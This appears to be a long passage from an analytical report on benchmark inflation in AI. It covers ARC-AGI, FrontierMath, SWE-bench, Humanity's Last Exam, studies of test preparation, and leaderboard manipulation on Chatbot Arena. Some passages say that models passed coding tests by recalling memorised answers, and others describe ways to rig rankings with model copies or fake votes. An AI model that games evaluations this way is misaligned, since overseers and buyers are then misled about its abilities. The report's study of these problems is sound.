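The original ARC-AGI benchmark consists of small visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5%, and ARC Prize presented the result with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the company's launch event.

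ARC Prize had tested o3 at two settings, which OpenAI chose. It used 400 public tasks and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the results:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Listed cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
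| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

On the semi-private tasks, the higher setting used about 170 times as much compute and scored 12 points more. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

These costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price, and has twice changed which model it uses. Its first published figure was $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was about ten times higher, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The $167 in the table seems to still use the o1-pro price. At the o3-pro price, it would be about $22.

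The choice of price also affected whether o3 qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. At the current rate, the run that scored 75.7% cost $2,680. At the March rate it would have cost about $20,000, and the run that scored 87.5% would have cost about $3.4 million.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. This was training on the test task, which the rules allowed, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training. ARC Prize mentioned the training in the first sentence of its report and added that it hadn't tested a version without it. OpenAI gave no further details, though some of its staff denied having fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark. That could be true if the puzzles were part of a much larger mix of training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the jump from 5% came from a better model and how much came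 from training on these tasks.

ARC Prize gained publicity from the event, but its report was more careful than most launch coverage. It called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts at each. ARC Prize also reported that a combination of programs from its Kaggle contest, which used little compute, had scored 81% on another private set. Nobody thought those programs were generally intelligent, so a high score on this benchmark couldn't by itself show that o3 was.

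OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one, on the same kind of semi-private set. With 100 tasks, chance would typically move such a score by about five points, so it doesn't explain the drop from 75.7%. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the one tested earlier. The released model could use less computing time on each answer, had been adapted for chat and other products, and had no direct training on ARC-AGI. Because all of these changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much each one contributed.

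At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, but 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize declined to count this as a score because the easier tasks tended to finish first. A company launching a product might have been tempted to report 82% as the score.

ARC Prize has since replaced the benchmark twice. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but within about a year the first two versions were effectively saturated, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in early 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

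That leaves little room for higher scores on the third version too, at least for a developer willing to pay. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states a limit of $10,000 per run, and both of those Astra runs cost more. ARC Prize's 2024 report had proposed a different sign that AGI had arrived, which was that people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. A perfect score on one set of games doesn't show that people can no longer invent such tasks.

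### FrontierMath

On the same day, OpenAI also announced that o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 25%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI had built the mathematics benchmark with undisclosed funding from OpenAI.

Epoch AI disclosed the funding that day in a revised version of its paper, but the disclosure drew little attention until January 2025, when a contractor complained online that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also revealed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said OpenAI supported keeping a separate set it couldn't see.

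Even if OpenAI kept its verbal promise not to train on the problems, access to them could have helped. Without breaking such a promise, a developer can test several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best, or see which areas of mathematics come up and prepare more material on those. A written contract could have ruled out these uses, or at least made clear which ones OpenAI considered acceptable.

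Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it can compare a model's performance on those problems and the rest. It also began testing models itself, and in April 2025 it found that the released o3 solved only about 10% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing time or an earlier set of problems, any of which could have produced OpenAI's higher score without contamination.

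A set of 50 problems can reveal only fairly large advantages. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about six percentage points. With chance variation in the other 250 or so problems included, a gap of less than about 13 points between the two sets could be due to chance. The comparison can therefore detect a model that has memorised most of the answers, but not one that gained a few points from advance knowledge of what the problems would be like.

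OpenAI's access evidently gave it no permanent lead. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 13 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's toughest problems, according to The Decoder, though GPT-5.5 was the older model. A rival's success in 2026 is also not evidence of how OpenAI got its 25% in 2024.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and later exposed its problems. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

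Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a cleaner version. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI removed any task that drew a serious objection from even one reviewer, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500, compared with 16% of the original set, which OpenAI took as confirmation that the old version had underestimated the model's ability. Some of the increase probably came from the new set being easier, since fewer than one in ten of its tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour.

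OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the tasks during training, because the code was public. It also showed that scores depended heavily on the harness. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with one early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Companies nevertheless began to feature SWE-bench Verified scores in their launches, and customers used them to choose products. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

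By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem report never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single mistake in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked whether two other mistakes were fixed. A further 5.1% had other faults.

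About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one task, the model's private reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the problem report didn't mention, and which it had apparently memorized from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leading models had gained over the previous six months.

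OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5 had the correct solutions while questioning the models and could have given hints, though OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI published examples of contaminated tasks but not how many there were. The audit therefore shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. It isn't evidence that anyone cheated, since public code easily gets into training data.

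OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. This may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI's first example of contamination was its own model, and the benchmark has faulty tests whatever the motive was.

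OpenAI recommended the replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, for five months. When OpenAI audited it in July 2026, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

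An 80.3% score is suspicious if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, because the model must have passed some of the broken ones. At least 7.7 percentage points of the score came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 14.4 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs, but that was the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. The rest, about four or five points, must have come from tasks with other faults, which a model could pass by luck, by guessing the unstated requirement, or from memory.

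OpenAI and Anthropic both knew about the risk of memorisation when they published their SWE-Bench Pro scores. Ganhotra found that OpenAI attached a note about it to GPT-5.5's score at launch in April 2026, and that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so other people can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks.

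### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of expert-level questions in many subjects, and its name suggests that it would remain difficult for AI for a long time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The early models, however, had no tools, and a model that can search the web may find the questions themselves, most of which are public.

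The starting score was also artificially low. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers had kept only questions that a chosen group of five models got wrong. This penalised those five models, so a new model that was equally good but made different mistakes would beat them on this exam, though not on a fair sample of questions. The effect could explain an early rise of several points, but hardly a rise to 74.2%.

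Some of the official answers were wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

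In July 2026 critics complained that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had helped create the exam. Wang ran Scale AI until Meta hired him in June 2025, The Decoder reports. Meta should disclose this conflict of interest when it publishes a score, but the connection isn't evidence of cheating. Any developer can study the public questions, so Meta would have a special advantage only if it had seen the private ones.

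### The cases by route

Most of these results involved more than one of the four routes to a higher score:

| Case | Training on the test set | Training on the test task | Selective reporting | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | Doesn't apply, as voters write new questions | Yes, Meta tuned it for chat | Yes, Meta advertised a version it didn't release | No sign |
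| o3 on ARC-AGI | No sign | Yes, on public training tasks | Little, as ARC Prize published both settings | Yes, up to 1,024 attempts per task |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Possible, but OpenAI promised not to | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, in models from three companies | Suspected | Unknown | Yes, through better harnesses |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Possible, as most questions are public | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, through tools |

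Faulty questions don't belong in any column, because they can raise or lower a developer's score without the developer doing anything. Selective reporting did the most to mislead users of Llama 4, since Meta advertised one model's score but released a different model. OpenAI also never released the version of o3 it tested, but no other o3 was available to confuse it with when the company announced the scores, and ARC Prize disclosed the model's training and number of attempts the same day.

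## Experiments on how far targeted preparation moves a score

The o3 case left open how much training on ARC-AGI puzzles had raised the model's score. Researchers can isolate such effects in models with public weights, because they can train and test those models themselves, but most of these models are much smaller than the ones companies announce as milestones.

### Older and newer models with equal preparation

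Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt coined the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They compared 56 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further to act as chatbots. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that resemble test preparation. For example, the makers of Qwen included instructions with answers in the initial training data, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

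Newer models often use more computing power too, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + gN

Here A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from random guessing and C is the computing power used for its initial training. Accuracy starts to rise, at rate α, once log C passes c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so g is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

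That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to differences that chance could explain. On MMLU the newer models finished half a point behind, or half a point ahead when the researchers favoured them by picking the best of several training settings for each.

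After equal training, models built with more computing power still did better, so the training did not simply lift every model to the same score, which could have hidden a real difference. The older models caught up because they gained far more from the training.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created the gap by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead again disappeared after both groups received more training.

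Memorised answers could also explain the newer models' success on MMLU, so the researchers changed the question format on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Testers normally score these by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers listed four options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Scoring MMLU without listed options removed their lead there. At equal computing power, the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but probably had no more knowledge.

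The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model some mathematics that is useful elsewhere, as well as the format of the test. The experiment shows that such practice is enough to explain the 19-point lead, but not that the newer models' arithmetic was worthless.

Giving the models equal preparation also changed their rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places. The improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of training compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. This finding concerns training efficiency, and customers may have gained in other ways. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after using a similar amount of training compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

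Practice also reduced the amount of initial training a model needed before an ability seemed to appear. Older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their initial training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, and then their scores climbed sharply, a pattern researchers call emergence. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, the climb began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many. Part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge therefore came from learning how to take the test.

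The main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how much targeted preparation the newer models had already received. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have to assume that their extra training was enough to make any earlier preparation irrelevant. The older models did catch up, which supports this assumption, as do similar results for 36 chat and instruction-following models and on five more benchmarks. However, none of the 56 models was a leading commercial system.

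### Agreement between benchmarks

If uneven preparation distorts rankings, equal preparation should make the rankings from different benchmarks more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used tune-before-test, which they call "train-before-test", and trained every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models.

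Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ordered about 24% of model pairs differently before tuning and about 12% after.

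Some of the worst disagreements were between tests of the same subject. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. At the lower figure, a buyer choosing a model for mathematics could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which benchmark they consulted.

The tuning itself might have produced this agreement. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before any tuning by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had come out. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning (τ = 0.78), so the common order evidently existed beforehand. The check worked less well for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), because instruction tuning makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

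After tuning, a single number for each model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This supports the assumption of one dominant ability in Chen and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis of developers.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions, and dropped six on which tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a tiny model and a large one are easy to rank correctly. Agreement about the ten best models, which matters more to most buyers, may be lower. A public leaderboard, LM-Harmony's *train-before-test*, now uses the method for people who plan to train a model on their own data.

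### What counts as equal preparation

An organiser still has to choose the practice material, and could unintentionally favour some models by picking a dataset that suits them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained copies of one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

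Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no separate training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches its most common one for that question. It never sees the correct answers. Training on the exact test questions seems to give little extra advantage, since models trained on half of MATH500 did almost equally well on the other half.

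Several research groups gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B extra training in reasoning. In the groups' own papers, the resulting versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, still kept a consistent lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but the 27 points combine scores from different papers, which may have tested under different conditions. Their preparation was also reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training some of the published versions received, so it may have improved the original model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format. They clearly show that little preparation was enough to reproduce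 most of the advertised gain.

A model can also score below its ability because a benchmark is unfamiliar. On a benchmark of diagnoses from hospital records, base models scored poorly at first. With the same preparation, they became about as accurate as human doctors on those cases, without being given a medical training set.

### Fresh questions in the same format

Another way to look for preparation is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their replacement, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

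A fall in scores means little if the new problems are harder, so the team matched them to the old ones on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. It then showed 19 people sets of five problems, four old and one new, and paid them for spotting the new one. They succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

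The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points. For a model that solves 80% of problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.6 points between two sets of this size, so a drop of 8 is far too large to be luck. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

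The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful about what went into the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the company's only one without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models whose scores fell could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

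Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that memorising questions raised GSM8K scores less than practising similar problems did. Scores fell by at most about 8 points on fresh questions, while equal practice removed an average lead of 19 points. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. As with the Ferry Test, using fresh questions would also not have revealed any practice of the format.

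### Altered questions and unreliable models

Researchers can also alter a benchmark's existing questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues describe earlier work in which Srivastava and colleagues turned questions into templates so that software could change the numbers for each test. The results suggested that even leading models had been trained on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A stricter test might count a question as solved only if the model answers every version correctly, which would lower most models' scores.

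Ordinary unreliability can also produce such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't prove that developers trained for the original questions. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any version of any question correctly, whether or not it has seen something similar. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all five versions of a question right 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. Its score falls by 11 points only because the scoring rule is stricter. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same questions, so a real model's score would fall more slowly as the number of versions grew.

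An evaluator could detect targeting by comparing single tries on the original wording with single tries on the variants, as GSM1k did with old and new problems. Random lapses would lower both scores equally, but a model that had practised the originals would do worse on the variants. A score that requires success on every version can't separate the two causes, but it should still matter to a customer who needs a job done correctly every time.

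### Rigging an average of many tasks

A benchmark with dozens of parts should be harder to target than one with a single subject. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows how much harder, using minimum numbers of tasks derived from published scores.

When the ranking uses the ordinary average, the best strategy is to train on the tasks where the model has the most room to improve. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 78%. The model needs 8 × 57 = 456 more points in total to match the leader. If training lifts a subject from 70% to 100%, it adds 30 points, so 16 subjects are enough.

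The study applied this reasoning to 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks, under four ways of combining the scores. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need:

| How the ranking combines tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
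| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average share of models beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The last method is the hardest to rig because it ignores the margin by which one model beats another. Raising a model's score on one subject from 30% to 100% adds 70 points to an ordinary total, but it hardly changes the share of models beaten if the model already beat most of its rivals on that subject. The drawback is that adding or removing one model can change the order of the others.

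These figures describe a mid-ranked model trying to reach first place. Models near the top need much less training, and their developers are the most likely to try. With the ordinary average, three of the 22 MMLU models (14%) could come first after training on five subjects or fewer. One of the three must be the existing leader, which needs no training. Under the last method, only the leader (5%) meets that limit.

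The calculation assumes that training raises a task's score to 100% and harms nothing else. Real training usually achieves less, so the true minimum would often be higher. But a developer who trains a model on the format of the whole test, as in the experiments on older and newer models, might raise its score on every task without using any of the test's questions.

### Rigging a ranking based on votes

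On a preference leaderboard, a developer can also help its model by entering copies of a second model. The best choice is one that usually loses to the developer's model but beats its rivals, so that each copy adds wins for the developer's model and losses for the others. *Leaderboard Hacking* simulated this with 55 models and just over 100,000 real votes from Arena. Ten copies produced an average gain of 2.7 places and a maximum of 15.

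Dishonest users could raise a model further by adding up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total. This moved some models up by as many as 20 places, and many of the votes were on contests that didn't involve the favoured model. Honest votes on carefully chosen questions also raised rankings. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the extra questions were in Hungarian, a language in which it did unusually well. Combining copies with chosen questions moved one model up 45 places.

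Nobody tried any of this on the live ranking, where Arena looks for automated voting and would have to accept ten copies of a model. Size also offers some protection, because the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in the simulation would take about half a million there. Specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer to the simulated size and so easier to move.

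*Leaderboard Hacking* also tested a correction that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With the correction, the largest gain from copies was 8 places instead of 15, but the average gain rose slightly, to 2.8. Most copying would produce small gains anyway, so the correction helps only against the extreme cases.

First place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) searches for the most influential votes in a set of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, put a different model in first place. Changing the leader took more reversals in other rankings, with 25 among 29,849 votes in an arena for questions about images and 46 among 3,355 in a smaller comparison of chatbots.

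An attacker would need to know exactly which votes to change, since changing the same number at random barely affected the overall ranking. The three votes mattered because the top two models were practically tied, with no good evidence that either was better. Putting one model ahead of its neighbour by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many changes on average. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found the same fragility in professional basketball, where reversing 15 of 109,892 results changed which team ranked first.

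## Statistical studies of release announcements and leaderboards

Case reports can't show how common targeting is, because people investigate the cases that look suspicious. Large records of published scores cover many more developers, including those nobody has accused of targeting. These records show a great deal of selection and unequal treatment, but the one study that tested for general score inflation on popular benchmarks didn't find it.

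### Which benchmarks companies show the public

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks in 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 developers that did well on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford University's list of notable models. Seven were Western, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four were Chinese. According to the page for the dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), a benchmark counted as "highlighted" only if the announcement named it and gave its score in a main table or figure. The researchers merged minor variants of a benchmark. They left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, because they wanted to know what companies show the general public.

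The study found 231 benchmarks in the release announcements. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The 15th most common appeared in only 16%. Two companies' announcements will therefore often have few tests in common.

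Selective reporting could produce this pattern. If two companies each run 40 benchmarks and publish the ten on which their own model does best, their lists will differ. But the lists could also differ if companies published everything they ran. The dataset includes tests of speech recognition, image editing and Chinese reading comprehension, which make sense only for some models. Developers also drop benchmarks that have become too easy and create new ones for untested abilities. Separating these explanations would require knowing which benchmarks each company ran but didn't publish. Companies rarely disclose that, and Baack and colleagues don't claim to know it.

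There is better evidence that companies change how they present a benchmark to suit the claims they want to make. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. A reader who sees a high score under "reasoning" may believe the model has shown a broader ability than it has.

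Developers also reported scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, more than half of them dating from 2025. A company that writes a test knows what is in it and can choose a subject that suits its model. But it may also be the first to need a test of that kind.

The study's evidence that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity is weaker than it looks. Baack and colleagues take it as a sign of this that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse criticised its answers in July 2025. But the exam was new in January and nearly half the year was still to come, so most mentions would probably have come after July anyway. The criticism could still have slowed the exam's spread.

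### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection is easier to study on a leaderboard, because outsiders can observe some of the models that never appear in the final ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined about two million contests, mostly from public records, with the history of the published ranking, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity.

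Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models competed on the arena. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting few contests. They had an interest in the answer, but they also had access to information that outsiders lacked.

The arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and didn't require them to publish the scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 of these models from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release and ten from Google. A separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. These counts could be too low, because the researchers saw only a sample of contests. They could also contain a few errors, because language models sometimes misstate who made them.

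The ranking's history fits the idea that other companies did the same. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another model a day later. Google could hardly have developed that model in a day, so it probably had several ready. This evidence is circumstantial, and large companies normally have several models ready.

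### What the best of 27 is worth

Even if Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their scores would have differed slightly because different users voted on different questions. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be two standard deviations above the variants' true level.

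The arena's scale turns this into points. For two closely matched models, the standard deviation of a score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives about 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. The average gain from luck alone is then:

| Equally good variants | Gain in standard deviations | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
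| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

These numbers are small on a scale where leading models score well over 1,000, but the leading models' scores are close together. In early 2026, the top model beat the one in 20th place 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only about 56 points. A gain of 22 points could therefore move a model up several places.

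Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live arena by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version probably suited the arena's voters better.

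The paper also has a simulation, which is less convincing. In one passage, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ in true quality, which the researchers had to choose.

### The arena's reply

The organisers published a reply soon after the paper appeared. They objected especially to the simulation, because it assumed large differences between variants. Using the arena's real data, they estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by about 11 points. The simple calculation in the table gives 14, so their figure is believable. They added that the arena keeps collecting votes after a release, which gradually removes the effect of early luck.

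The organisers were mostly right on this point. If one variant really is better than the others, choosing it is ordinary product development, and its high score is accurate. The score misleads if the variant won by luck and few new votes arrive to correct it, or if the company then releases a different model, as Meta did with Llama 4. It can also mislead because a variant chosen to please the arena's voters may be no better for other users.

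The organisers also said that they had publicly described the testing in March 2024 and that any developer could ask for it. In their view, large companies tested more models because they built more, and Cohere had also tested several. Singh and colleagues answer that Cohere's private variants were part of the study and that Cohere had never entered any before. Both accounts can be true. A rule that is open to everybody still favours companies that know about it and have the money to build 27 variants, but the paper doesn't show that the arena refused anyone.

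The organisers also objected that the two identical copies' scores agreed within the margin of error. That is correct, but the experiment works for this reason, since identical models should differ only by luck and the company would have been free to publish the luckier score.

### Unequal access to votes and questions

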